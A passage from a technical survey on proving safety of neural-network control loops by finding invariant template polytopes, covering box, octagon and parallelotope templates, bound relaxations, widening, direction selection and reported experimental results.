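The search can reach a polytope that is not invariant but that no small change improves. This happened to Ben Sassi and colleagues with the Van der Pol oscillator, run backwards in time so that its equilibrium is stable. They started with an octagon inside the square from −1 to 1 in both variables. When the search got stuck, they replaced the square with the smallest box around the current polytope, which tightened the bounds and let the search continue. It then found a smaller polytope that was invariant.

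During an update, a face can move so far out that it no longer touches the polytope, and its linear program then has no finite optimum. Normalizing the offsets fixes this. When faces turn, the method cannot guarantee that the polytope stays inside R, so it has to check afterwards. If the program that computes the changes has no solution, the user has to restart with different limits or another first guess.

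The lower bounds can also be very loose. Ben Sassi and Girard give the polynomial y⁴ − 3y³ − 1.5y² + 10y on the interval from −5 to 5. Its minimum is −7.5, but the relaxation returns −837.5. It gets that value by setting one copy of y to 5 and the other three to −5, although all four stand for the same number. A method based on semidefinite programming found the exact minimum but took 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.015 for the relaxation. They say that gaps of this size are typical when the minimum lies far from the boundary of the domain, and they suggest splitting the domain.

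A companion paper, *Controller synthesis for robust invariance of polynomial dynamical systems using linear programming* (Ben Sassi and Girard, 2012), adds bounded disturbances and searches for the controller and the invariant set together. *Computing Robust Forward Invariant Sets of Multidimensional Non-linear Systems via Geometric Deformation* (Ameen, Mukhopadhyay and Qaddoumi, 2021) repairs a polytope by moving its corners, so the template is no longer fixed. The method covers any Lipschitz continuous system with a bounded additive disturbance, which in principle includes ReLU loops. The paper tests it on systems with two and three state variables.

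### Replacing the relaxation with a neural verifier

A ReLU network isn't a polynomial, so the blossom doesn't apply to a neural loop. For every face, a replacement has to supply a certified bound on the new offset and multipliers that measure how this bound changes with the offsets.

Bounding the offsets is the easier part. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) rewrites the whole closed loop as a single ReLU network, so an ordinary verifier can bound the offset in any direction. The network carries the state x past the controller using the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

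The multipliers are available if the bound comes from a linear program over P(d), such as the triangle relaxation or CROWN's final linear expression. Linear programming duality then gives

ĝᵢ(d + α) ≤ ĝᵢ(d) + Σⱼ λᵢⱼαⱼ, with λᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

This holds only if the neuron ranges used in the relaxation are also valid for the new polytope. The program can ensure this by computing the ranges over a region that contains every polytope the step allows. This region plays the same role as the rectangle R. Small steps help because a larger region gives looser bounds.

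A mixed-integer program doesn't provide such multipliers directly, but if a solver splits the problem into cases, each case is a linear program with its own multipliers. The second program can then include one constraint for each face in each case.

The second program then minimizes t subject to

ĝᵢ(d) + Σⱼ λᵢⱼαⱼ − dᵢ − αᵢ ≤ t for every face i, with |αᵢ| ≤ ε.

If the optimum is zero or less and the new polytope is non-empty, it is invariant.

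For example, near the octagon with offsets 2.5, the exact offset map is linear in the offsets, so the sensitivities are exact. With ε = 0.1, a single linear program lowers the offsets of the x₁ and x₁ + x₂ face pairs and raises those of the other two pairs. Every face then passes with a margin of at least 0.03.

| Repair of the octagon with offsets 2.5 | x₁ faces | x₂ faces | x₁ + x₂ faces | x₁ − x₂ faces |
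|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting back to the successors | 2.10 | 2.21 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Largest equal offsets | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| One sensitivity step | 2.40 | 2.59 | 2.45 | 2.60 |

The sensitivity step gives the largest polytope because it shrinks the candidate only where the loop requires it. The loop here is made up and has three linear pieces, and the examples of Ben Sassi and colleagues contain no network, so it is not yet known how well the approach works with a realistic controller.

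### Growing past the target and then tightening

One can also grow a small candidate instead of shrinking a large one, by starting from the support values s of the initial states and repeating d ← max(s, g(d)). The growth may never finish. In the two-variable loop, offsets that all start at 0.5 approach 0.592 and 0.615 but never reach them.

Sometimes the growth doesn't converge. Miné, in *Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, gives a program in which interval analysis bounds a variable's size by 128 + 16n after n passes. The variable never exceeds 128, but intervals cannot express the relation between variables that proves it. For the switched linear system from the notebook, the half-widths also increase forever with boxes, but with free directions, growth from the square stops after three passes at an invariant polygon with ten corners.

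Program analysis deals with this by widening. When an offset keeps rising, the analysis deliberately raises it further than g requires and tests again. If the larger polytope passes, ordinary tightening can recover some of the lost precision.

In the two-variable loop, the octagon with offsets of 0.5 fails because its slanted faces require 0.54. The octagon passes when all offsets are doubled to 1, and tightening then reduces them to 0.592 and 0.615.

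A common form of widening raises the unstable offsets to infinity. For this loop, that gives the whole plane, which is invariant but useless. Tightening cannot make the offsets finite again, because an unbounded polytope has unbounded successors. The overshoot therefore has to be finite, and a saturating controller also limits its size. The working range from 0.71 to 2.17 spans a factor of about 3, so repeated doubling from below always lands inside it. Multiplying by 5 can skip the range, for example by going from 0.5 to 2.5.

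*Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants* describes missing some true properties as a necessary compromise for an analysis that is automatic, sound and guaranteed to terminate. In a neural-network control loop, for example, tightening may stop before it reaches the smallest invariant polytope.

### Where the first guess comes from

An arbitrarily chosen polytope is rarely invariant. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) tested given polytopes for randomly generated linear plants with neural controllers and found that none were invariant, which it describes as expected for random systems.

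Simulation only requires running the loop. The offsets are the support values of the states that many recorded trajectories visit after they settle. These offsets reflect the loop's real behaviour, including saturation, but they tend to be too small because random disturbances seldom follow the worst sequence. Suppose the sampled offsets in the two-variable loop reach 90% of the limits 0.592 and 0.615. The resulting octagon fails, but doubling it gives offsets of 1.07 and 1.11, which pass. A simulated guess is therefore best suited to growing and widening.

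Linearization replaces the loop with its linear part around an equilibrium. Exact linear methods, such as Trodden's single linear program, can then find an invariant shape to scale up. Linearization cannot supply the upper limit on the scale. For the two-variable loop, the linear model predicts that every octagon with equal offsets above 0.71 is invariant, but the true range ends at 2.17. Linearization can also miss invariant sets. In the earlier loop with equilibria at −2, 0 and 2, the linear model at 0 is unstable, yet the interval from −3 to 3 is invariant.

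A Lyapunov function V decreases along trajectories of the undisturbed loop, so each level set, meaning the states with V(x) ≤ c, is invariant for that loop. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) addresses how to construct such functions for piecewise linear loops with a single equilibrium. The level sets can cover much more than the neighbourhood of an equilibrium, but the template polytope around one of them needn't be invariant, because its corners stick out beyond the level set.

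If V decreases fast enough, the corners do not prevent invariance. A polytope is invariant if it lies between two level sets of V and the loop maps the outer one into the inner one. In the linear range of the two-variable loop, V can be the squared distance from the origin. An octagon with equal offsets r contains the disc of radius r, and its corners are 1.082r from the origin. One step multiplies the distance from the origin by 0.8 and adds at most 0.141, so all successors lie within 0.866r + 0.141 of the origin. This bound is at most r when r is at least 1.06, which proves invariance for r from 1.06 to 1.63, where the linear range ends. The corners of a square are 1.414r from the origin, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.131r, which is already more than r, so the argument fails for squares of every size.

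## Invariants that fixed directions cannot express

No box, square or otherwise, is invariant for the two-variable loop, and the proof needs only the box's widths.

Take a box anywhere in the plane, with width L₁ in x₁ and L₂ in x₂. The next x₁ is 0.5657(x₁ − x₂) + w₁. Because x₁ and x₂ vary independently in a box, the next values of x₁ fill an interval of width 0.5657(L₁ + L₂) + 0.2. The next x₂ depends on x₁ + x₂, which covers a range of width L₁ + L₂. It rises at a rate of 0.5657 while the controller is within its limits and at a rate of 1 beyond them, so its interval is at least as wide. An invariant box would therefore need

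0.5657(L₁ + L₂) + 0.2 ≤ L₁ and 0.5657(L₁ + L₂) + 0.2 ≤ L₂.

Adding the two inequalities gives 1.131(L₁ + L₂) + 0.4 ≤ L₁ + L₂, which is impossible. Without the disturbance, the only solution is a box containing just the origin.

The loop itself is well behaved, since every octagon with equal offsets between 0.71 and 2.17 is invariant.

### Boxes for linear loops

For a linear loop x⁺ = Ax + w, one number decides whether an invariant box exists. Take a box centred on the origin with half-widths h₁, …, hₙ, and let each wᵢ lie between −δᵢ and δᵢ. The largest next value of xᵢ is

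|aᵢ₁|h₁ + … + |aᵢₙ|hₙ + δᵢ,

because a box has a corner for every combination of signs, including the one that makes all the terms positive. Write |A| for the matrix of absolute values. The box is invariant exactly when

|A|h + δ ≤ h.

If every δᵢ is positive, such an h exists exactly when the spectral radius of |A|, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. If it is below 1, the sum δ + |A|δ + |A|²δ + … converges and gives the smallest invariant box. Conversely, if the inequality holds, |A| shrinks h by at least a fixed factor, so the powers of |A| tend to zero. The same condition applies to boxes centred elsewhere, with widths in place of half-widths.

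The two-variable loop is stable in its linear range, where its matrix has spectral radius 0.8. Replacing the matrix entries with their absolute values changes 0.5657(x₁ − x₂) to 0.5657(x₁ + x₂) and raises the spectral radius to 1.131.

When A has no negative entries, as in a simple model of rooms exchanging heat, |A| equals A and every stable loop has an invariant box. Stable loops with triangular matrices also have one, because the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries. Mechanical systems, such as the earlier object with a position and a velocity, generally don't. In discrete time, position changes by the time step τ times velocity, so the first inequality for an undisturbed loop is h₁ + τh₂ ≤ h₁, and the box must have zero width in velocity whatever the controller. This obstacle doesn't arise when every state variable has its own input, and Harapanahalli and Coogan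 cite a 2021 paper by Saoud and Sanfelice on verifying invariant boxes for such systems.

### Parallelotopes

A parallelotope is a box in changed coordinates y = Tx, so the same test applies to |TAT⁻¹|. If A is stable and all its eigenvalues are real, some T makes TAT⁻¹ triangular, so an invariant parallelotope exists.

Harapanahalli and Coogan find an invariant polytope for an object with position x₁ and velocity x₂, in continuous time, by applying the force u = −2x₁ − 3x₂. In the coordinates y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = −x₁ − x₂, the motion becomes ẏ₁ = −y₁ and ẏ₂ = −2y₂. Each coordinate shrinks toward zero independently of the other, so every box around the origin in y is invariant.

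Complex eigenvalues set a limit. Suppose a loop with two state variables has the eigenvalues λ = a ± bi. Whatever the coordinates, its matrix has diagonal entries a + t and a − t for some t, and off-diagonal entries whose product is −(b² + t²). For |t| up to |a|, the matrix of absolute values has spectral radius

|a| + √(b² + 2t²),

and for larger |t| it is higher still. The best choice is t = 0, so an undisturbed loop has an invariant parallelogram exactly when

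|Re λ| + |Im λ| ≤ 1.

If disturbances can act in every direction, the inequality must be strict. For the two-variable loop, the sum is 0.5657 + 0.5657 = 1.131, so no parallelogram inside the linear range is invariant either.

With more state variables, meeting the strict condition for every eigenvalue is enough but no longer necessary. The loop x⁺ = 0.9(x₃, x₁, x₂) moves each coordinate to the next position and shrinks it, so every axis-aligned cube centred at the origin is invariant. Yet two of its eigenvalues, −0.45 ± 0.78i, fail the condition because the absolute values of their real and imaginary parts add up to 1.23.

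### Regular polygons and weak damping

In suitable coordinates, a complex pair of eigenvalues rotates the state by an angle θ and multiplies its distance from the origin by ρ. Take a regular polygon with m sides at distance r from the origin, and let φ = π/m be half the angle between neighbouring faces. Its corners lie at distance r/cos φ. After the rotation, with θ between 0 and 2φ, the corner that reaches furthest towards a given face is at an angle φ − θ from that face's direction. It stays inside when

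ρ cos(φ − θ) ≤ cos φ.

If θ exceeds 2φ, one can first subtract multiples of 2φ, since rotating the polygon by 2φ leaves it unchanged. For m = 4, the condition reduces to the one for parallelograms.

The table applies this to the linear range of the two-variable loop, where θ is 45 degrees and ρ is 0.8. One face of each polygon points along x₁, and the last column includes the disturbance.

| Sides | New offset divided by old, no disturbance | Smallest invariant offset |
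|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.55 | none |
| 4 | 1.13 | none |
| 5 | 0.98 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The pentagon leaves so little room for the disturbance that it would have to extend far beyond the linear range, where these numbers no longer apply. Hexagons with offsets from 1.27 to 1.46 fit inside that range, so they are invariant for the neural loop. Nine sides work slightly worse than eight, because a 45-degree step rotates the octagon exactly onto itself.

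Short time steps are less forgiving. Suppose the state spirals inwards continuously, turning at a rate ω while its distance from the equilibrium decays at a rate α. At the end of a face, the rotation moves the state outwards at speed ωr tan φ, and the damping pulls it inwards at speed αr. The polygon is therefore invariant when

tan(π/m) ≤ α/ω.

The time step has dropped out, and only the ratio of damping to oscillation remains.

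| Damping divided by oscillation | Distance left after one full turn | Faces needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 32 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 315 |

If the steps of the two-variable loop were samples of such a spiral, the ratio would be 0.28, and a polygon that is invariant at every instant would need 12 faces.

Irregular polygons need at least as many faces as regular ones. Let β be the angle whose tangent is α/ω. The rotation carries states outwards only on the part of a face that comes before its nearest point to the equilibrium, so that part can span an angle of at most β. The part after the nearest point can span more, but the face then ends farther from the equilibrium than it began, and the corners must return to their original distance after a full turn. The parts before and after the nearest point therefore each span at most β on average, so m faces cover at most 2mβ of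 the full circle.

The same minimum number of faces applies when the oscillation is one mode of a larger linear loop. The mode moves in a plane through the equilibrium, and this plane cuts an invariant polytope in an invariant polygon with no more sides than the polytope has faces. A mode with a ratio of 0.01 therefore requires at least 315 faces, however many other variables there are. The cube in the earlier example is consistent with this bound, because the plane of its oscillation cuts it in a regular hexagon.

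### Some polytope always works for a stable linear loop

Fiacchini and Alamir report a more reassuring theorem, from work by Blanchini and coauthors, that an uncertain linear system is stable exactly when it has a contractive polytope, meaning one that the system maps into a smaller copy of itself.

For a single stable matrix A, the existence half follows from the earlier argument with two level sets. Some ellipsoid E is mapped by A into qE for some q below 1, so any polytope P between E and E/q is invariant. If P fits more closely around E, A maps P into a smaller copy of itself, and for any bounded disturbance, a large enough multiple of P remains invariant.

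The directions in this proof come from the system, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a template chosen beforehand will work. It also doesn't limit the number of faces. With weak damping, q is close to 1, the gap between E and E/q is thin, and P needs many faces to fit in it.

The theorem, like Trodden's linear program, applies to a neural loop only near a stable equilibrium inside one of the network's linear pieces, and only if the polytope fits inside that piece.

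### The first experiment on neural loops

Bacci and colleagues tested templates on networks trained by reinforcement learning. Their procedure starts from the initial states. At each step, it encloses the successor states in a union of template polyhedra, with a separate polyhedron for each action the network can choose and each case in the plant's dynamics. They compute each offset with a mixed-integer program.

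The search succeeds when the newest set X_k lies inside the union of the earlier ones, X₀ to X_{k−1}, and none of them contains an unsafe state. That union is then invariant, since every successor of a state in X_t is in X_{t+1}, and X_k is already in the union. The search may also run forever, and it stops without a verdict if a set contains an unsafe state, because the enclosure may include states that the loop never reaches.

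The experiments covered three control problems:

- A bouncing ball has a height and a velocity, and returns from the ground at 90% of its speed. The network can hit it downwards or do nothing, and has to keep it bouncing.
- In cruise control, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s. The network sees the distance and its own speed, then accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s². The state has six variables, and a distance of zero is a crash.
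- In cart-pole, the network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright. The state has four variables, and the dynamics are nonlinear.

The networks had two hidden layers, with 32 neurons per layer for the ball problem and 64 for the others. The table gives the number of trained networks, or agents, proved safe within 300 seconds each. The averages include only successful runs.

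| Problem | Template | Agents proved safe | Steps to closure | Polyhedra | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Box | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagon | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control | Box or octagon | none | – | – | – |
| Cruise control | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, noisy sensors | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
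| Cart-pole | Box or octagon | none | – | – | – |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s steps | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.02 s steps | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

The noisy sensors could misread distance and speed by up to 0.05. For comparison, the team tried using the network alone to compute the ranges of observations that lead to each action, but this failed on every agent.

Each cruise-control agent had to reach a minimum score in simulation before verification, so the agents were not a random sample. The printed starting conditions also seem to contain a mistake. The following car starts at 36 m/s and the smallest starting gap is 30 m, but braking from 36 to 28 m/s at 1 m/s² uses up 32 m of the gap, so no controller could be safe from there.

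### Why leaving out directions helped

On cruise control, boxes and octagons fail for different reasons.

A box bounds the two cars' positions separately, but the network reacts to the distance between them. If each position interval is 10 m wide, the box contains distances that differ by up to 20 m, and it cannot express the fact that the controller is correcting them. The lead car's interval stays the same width. The follower's interval widens at each step by the step length times the width of its speed interval, less whatever the split by action removes. In the example that Bacci and colleagues plot, the smallest distance in the boxes eventually reaches zero, even though the agent is safe.

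Octagons include the difference between the two positions as a direction, so they keep the distance away from zero. But they also bound each position separately, and the lead car advances 2.8 m per step, so no bounded set of positions can be invariant under any controller. After four steps, an interval of positions 10 m wide no longer overlaps its starting position. Every new octagon therefore contains states that no earlier one did, and the union never stops growing.

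The custom template bounds only four quantities from above and below: the follower's acceleration, the lead car's speed, the difference between the cars' speeds and the distance between them. The resulting polyhedra are unbounded in the direction in which both cars move forward together. This is harmless because neither a crash nor the network's choice of action depends on where the cars are on the road.

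For cart-pole, the custom template is an octagon in the pole's angle and angular velocity and leaves out the cart's position and speed. Bounding the two angular variables also keeps the interval arithmetic for the nonlinear terms usable. But the network observes the cart's position and speed, so a proof with this template has to cover every value of both.

In the two-variable loop, a union of boxes can succeed only if the program also cuts the boxes into small pieces. The controller's output is continuous, so there are no separate actions to split on. Without these cuts, each step would produce a single box at least 13% wider than the last, and the union of these boxes would never become invariant.

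### What later tests add

Later work has mostly moved away from fixed axes. Harapanahalli and colleagues used parallelotopes in their leader-follower test. Song and colleagues train a second, invertible network that maps the state into new coordinates, then use the verifier to check whether a fixed box in those coordinates is invariant.

They tried this on 45 given controllers for a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simplified vertical-takeoff aircraft, all without disturbance, and found an invariant set for every one. An earlier method found none with the controllers held fixed, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because that method was designed to train the controller and the set together. They did not test boxes in the original coordinates.

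Its measurements indicate how well such boxes would work. To estimate roughly how box-like the sets are, we can divide their median volume by the volume of a box whose sides are the median ranges of the variables.

| System | State variables | Share of the enclosing box filled | The same for a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 51% | 79% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3% | 31% |
| Aircraft | 6 | 0.3% | 8% |

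The sets for the two larger systems must be strongly slanted or curved. Other invariant sets for the same controllers could be closer to boxes, since the training only has to find one that works.

If the designer can change the controller, they can choose the set first and then train the controller to make it invariant. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this for a position-velocity system. After 625 training iterations, a network with three hidden neurons made a non-convex region invariant. The region was a union of two convex sets already known to allow this, and the paper notes that some regions cannot be made invariant at all.

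None of these studies compares boxes, octagons and a custom template on the same controllers, so the 2021 results remain the most direct evidence on how much the template matters for neural loops.

### Telling the causes of failure apart

A search may fail because no safe invariant set exists, because the template cannot express any that exist, or because the bounds are too loose to prove that a set in the template is invariant. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and tests can distinguish them.

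The set of all states that the loop can reach from X₀ is invariant. If it contains no unsafe state, it is a safe invariant set, though it may be unbounded or have a complicated shape. So if no safe invariant set contains X₀, the loop can reach an unsafe state from X₀, and simulating one such trajectory proves that the loop is unsafe.

When no starting states are given, one can apply the backward cut to a closed, bounded safe region, discarding only states that provably leave it. If no states remain, the region contains no invariant set. Conversely, if the loop is continuous and the region contains no invariant set, the exact version of this cut removes every state after finitely many passes.

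To show that the template itself prevents a safety proof, one can grow a polytope from the starting states X₀ using only successors that the loop actually produces. Each pass picks states in the current polytope, computes their successors and raises the offsets just enough to include them. Because the offset map is monotone, every invariant polytope of the template that contains X₀ must also contain each of these polytopes. If one of them contains an unsafe state, no polytope of the template can prove safety from X₀. The test uses no upper bounds, so loose bounds cannot affect this result.

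For example, if the two-variable loop starts at the origin and states are unsafe when |x₁| or |x₂| exceeds 3, no box can prove the loop safe. When each update evaluates the loop at the corners of the box with the worst disturbance, the half-width in x₂ grows from 0 to 0.10, 0.21, 0.34 and so on, and passes 3 at the eleventh update. The octagon with offsets 0.592 and 0.615 does prove the loop safe, so the failure is due to the box template.

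Loose bounds show up as a gap between the furthest simulated successor and the verifier's bound. When the offset lies in that gap, as it does with interval bounds on the octagon's x₂ face, the test is undecided and tighter bounds are worth computing.

According to Song and colleagues, a "false" result from the verifier α,β-CROWN means that some state in the candidate leaves it, and "unknown" means that the verifier could not decide. A "false" result rules out only that choice of offsets, so other offsets in the same template may still work.

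Splitting the candidate into smaller boxes usually resolves an "unknown" result. Ye and colleagues prove that if a state's successor lies in the interior of the target set, every sufficiently small box around that state passes the test, provided the error of the bounds vanishes as the boxes shrink. If the successor lies exactly on the boundary, boxes around the state may never pass, however small they are. For a ReLU network with a linear plant, the mixed-integer program gives an exact answer if the solver finishes.

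Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the cruise-control agents remain safe when the sensors are noisy. However, their procedure never proves an agent unsafe. Each of the other 17 agents may crash, the proof may need further directions, or the procedure may have run out of time. A simulated crash under the worst sensor errors would show that an individual agent is unsafe, but the paper doesn't report searching for one.

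## Choosing and changing the directions

If a search fails because of the template, one can look for better directions for the same controller, or change the controller until simple directions are enough. Guesswork and heuristics are acceptable ways to choose directions. A bad choice can make the search fail, but no false proof will pass as a result, because every candidate still has to satisfy ĝ(d) ≤ d.

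### Directions from the linearized loop

For a linear loop x⁺ = Ax + w, the state's contribution to the new offset of face i is the largest value of cᵢ·Ax over P(d). Since cᵢ·Ax = (Aᵀcᵢ)·x, this maximum is the support value of P(d) in the direction Aᵀcᵢ.

If Aᵀcᵢ is a positive multiple of a template direction cⱼ, the support value is the same multiple of dⱼ, and the step adds no error. If Aᵀcᵢ falls between template directions, the largest value occurs at a corner where several faces meet, and these corners stick out beyond the set the polytope is meant to enclose.

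In the linear range of the two-variable loop, the octagon has no such loss. Applying Aᵀ to the direction of x₁ gives 0.8 times the unit direction of x₁ − x₂. The second application gives the direction of −x₂, and the eighth returns to the direction of x₁, so one starting direction generates all eight face directions of the octagon.

A template that is closed in this way has the smallest offsets that any convex invariant set allows. For a stable linear loop, Raković and Trodden characterize the smallest closed convex invariant set by an equation for its support function h. With a single matrix A, it reads

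h(z) = h(Aᵀz) + (the support value of W in direction z), for every direction z.

In a closed template, the equations for the template directions involve only each other and are the same as the fixed-point equations for the offsets. Each face of the smallest invariant polytope therefore touches the smallest convex invariant set. For the x₁ face, repeated substitution gives the series 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1414 + 0.64 × 0.1 + …, which sums to 0.592, the limit found by tightening.

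Without a disturbance, fewer faces can be enough. Start from |x₁| ≤ 1 and keep adding the inequality that Aᵀ produces from the last one. The new inequalities become weaker because A is stable, and eventually the existing ones imply the next. For the two-variable loop, this happens after three pairs of faces:

|x₁| ≤ 1, |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 1.77 and |x₂| ≤ 1.56.

This hexagon is invariant for the undisturbed loop, but two of its three pairs of faces have no margin for a disturbance. With the disturbance, no hexagon with these directions is invariant for the neural loop, whatever its offsets. In the linear model with the same disturbance, the smallest invariant hexagon with these directions lets x₁ + x₂ reach 5.2, far beyond the 2.30 at which the controller reaches its limit. Adding faces that bound x₁ + x₂ makes an invariant polytope possible, because the next x₂ depends on that sum.

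A template can also work if it is only nearly closed. Suppose the loop turned the state by 50 degrees per step instead of 45. Each Aᵀcᵢ would then land 5 degrees from the nearest octagon direction, where a regular octagon extends 3.2% further than at the middle of a face. The shrinkage factor per step would rise only slightly, from 0.8 to 0.826. A loop that loses only 1% of its distance per step has a much smaller tolerance, since each Aᵀcᵢ would have to land within about 1.4 degrees of an octagon direction.

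Modal coordinates are the simplest closed template. Each real eigenvalue λ of A has a direction c that satisfies Aᵀc = λc, and n independent directions like this give an invariant parallelotope with 2n faces. A complex pair of eigenvalues rotates the directions. They return exactly only if the rotation angle is a rational fraction of a full turn, so in general one stops adding directions when the next is close enough to an existing one.

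Raković and Trodden report that a systematic method for designing the directions now exists for linear loops, but they leave the design for loops with a varying matrix to future research. A ReLU loop resembles the varying case because its matrix changes from one linear piece to another. Their theory also requires stability under every sequence of matrices, which the two-variable loop lacks because its matrix in the saturated range is unstable.

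One can still multiply a direction by each piece's transposed matrix. In the saturated range, this turns (1, 1) into (1.57, 0.43), the same direction that the backward cut added to the octagon with offsets 2.5. With q pieces, k rounds can produce up to qᵏ directions from each starting direction, so the list needs pruning.

### Directions from the network's weights

The method in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* computes a new template at every time step. Its inputs are the current directions C and the network's weight matrices, and it passes the directions forward one layer at a time:

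1. For a layer y = Vx + b, replace C with CV†, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. If V is square and invertible, these are exactly the face directions of the transformed polytope.
2. If the layer has more outputs than inputs, its outputs lie in a flat subset of the larger space. Add pairs of opposite directions perpendicular to this subset, taken from the singular value decomposition of V.
3. After a ReLU, add the direction −eᵢ for each neuron i, because its output cannot be negative.
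4. At the end, compare the directions in pairs and discard one of any two whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The experiments used 0.98, which merges directions less than about 11.5 degrees apart.

The method does this separately for the plant's linear part and for the controller's contribution, then combines the two lists. If the weight matrices have full rank, the template describes bounded polytopes. The template is not guaranteed to be tight, because a layer with fewer outputs than inputs discards information that the pseudoinverse cannot recover.

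These directions describe where the set goes, whereas Aᵀ gives the directions that determine the next offsets. For a linear loop, the forward step uses CA⁻¹ and the backward step uses CA. The two steps give the same directions for the octagon in the linear range, but generally give different ones.

On the two-variable loop, one forward pass from the box template can be done by hand. The plant's matrix contributes the directions (0.88, 0.5) and (−0.88, 0.5), and the controller's part contributes the coordinate axes. With the opposite directions included, the new template has eight faces. It allows an invariant polytope, although the box template does not. The smallest such polytope has an area of 3.3, compared with 1.2 for the smallest one from the octagon template, which also has eight faces.

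The published tests cover a double integrator and a quadrotor, both linear plants with ReLU controllers. The double integrator has two state variables, and its controller has hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. The quadrotor has six state variables, its controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the test uses a horizon of 12 steps. ReachLP, the method from *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, splits the initial set either uniformly or with guidance from simulation. ReachLipBnB also splits the initial set and uses Lipschitz bounds.

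| Plant | Method | Offsets computed | Total time | Time per offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Adaptive | 74 | 10.0 s | 0.13 s |
| Double integrator | ReachLP, guided | 24 | 1.1 s | 0.05 s |
| Double integrator | ReachLP, uniform | 24 | 6.0 s | 0.25 s |
| Double integrator | ReachLipBnB | 24 | 2.5 s | 0.10 s |
| Quadrotor | Adaptive | 426 | 214 s | 0.50 s |
| Quadrotor | ReachLP, guided | 144 | 19 s | 0.13 s |
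| Quadrotor | ReachLP, uniform | – | over 27 hours | – |
| Quadrotor | ReachLipBnB | 192 | 2,170 s | 11.3 s |

In the paper's plots, the adaptive sets are clearly the tightest, especially at later steps. The directions are probably only part of the reason, because the adaptive method also computes each offset from the initial box through all the steps at once. This avoids the error that builds up when each step starts from the previous enclosure.

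This way of computing offsets suits a finite horizon, but it doesn't prove invariance. The polytope for step k + 1 encloses the states that the loop reaches from the initial box. It doesn't necessarily enclose the successors of every state in the polytope for step k, so the step-k polytope may not be invariant even if it contains the next one. To use the method here, one would fix the directions from a late step and run the usual test over the whole polytope. For larger problems, the paper proposes tighter bounds and branching on neurons instead of states.

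### Adding a direction where a proof fails

One can also start with a small template and use failed proofs to choose which directions to add. This is called counterexample-guided refinement in program analysis and verification. When an enclosure contains an unsafe state, the verifier checks whether a real trajectory reaches it. If none does, the verifier refines the enclosure to exclude that state. The adaptive polytopes paper cites a 2017 version for template polyhedra by Bogomolov, Frehse, Giacobbe and Henzinger, which finds new directions by solving convex optimization problems.

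When a face fails the invariance test, the natural direction to add is the one that the face depends on. In the two-variable loop, the box template fails first on the x₁ faces, because the next x₁ depends on x₁ − x₂. Adding this direction and its opposite gives the hexagon template described above. The hexagon fails on the x₂ faces, whose worst states maximize x₁ + x₂. Adding that direction and its opposite gives the octagon template, and the search succeeds.

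For a larger network, the verifier can supply the direction. CROWN's bound on the x₂ face was 0.606(x₁ + x₂) + 0.114 + w₂, and its coefficients give the direction x₁ + x₂. If the bound comes from a mixed-integer program instead, the gradient of cᵢ·F(x) at the worst state gives the direction, provided that state lies inside a linear piece.

Adding faces never invalidates an invariant polytope found earlier, because a new face can sit far enough out not to cut it. The smallest invariant polytope around the starting states can therefore only shrink or stay the same. But the process is not guaranteed to end, and it cannot succeed on a weakly damped oscillation that needs 315 faces until the template has at least that many.

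Before adding a direction, it helps to check whether the counterexample is real or comes from a loose bound. Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, tested such a check in a related setting, where a safe set consists of the states at which a second network's output is at most zero, and training reshapes that network until the set passes verification. An earlier procedure treated every state that failed a loose bound as a violation. Chung and Kousik first checked each one with a mixed-integer program, and tightened the verification if it was a false alarm. On a double integrator, their verified set was three times as large, and training took 113 iterations instead of 444.

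They also warn that correcting a network at one state can break it at another, so this kind of repair may never finish. Adding faces to a template for a fixed controller avoids that problem, though the number of faces grows.

### More directions than state variables

An extra direction is only useful if the verifier makes use of it. Most bounding tools work on boxes, and a polytope with more face directions than state variables is not a box in any choice of n coordinates. The lifted embedding of Harapanahalli and Coogan makes it one by giving the loop m coordinates, one for each row of a matrix H:

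y = Hx, with lower and upper bounds on each entry of y.

Each row contributes two opposite faces, so the polytope has 2m. To write the loop in terms of y, they choose a matrix H⁺ with H⁺H = I, which recovers x as H⁺y. The motion is then

ẏ = H f(H⁺y, π(H⁺y), w).

The points of the form y = Hx make up an n-dimensional subspace, and trajectories that start in it stay in it. Any vector N with NᵀH = 0 satisfies Nᵀy = 0 on this subspace. The method uses these equations to shrink the box on each face.

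Their example is an object with position x₁, velocity x₂ and force u = −2x₁ − 3x₂. No box around the origin is invariant. If the rows of H instead give x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, each limited to the range from −1 to 1, the polytope is a hexagon. The extra equation is y₁ + y₂ = y₃, so on the face y₁ = 1 the velocity is y₂ = y₃ − 1. This is never positive, so the state cannot leave through that face.

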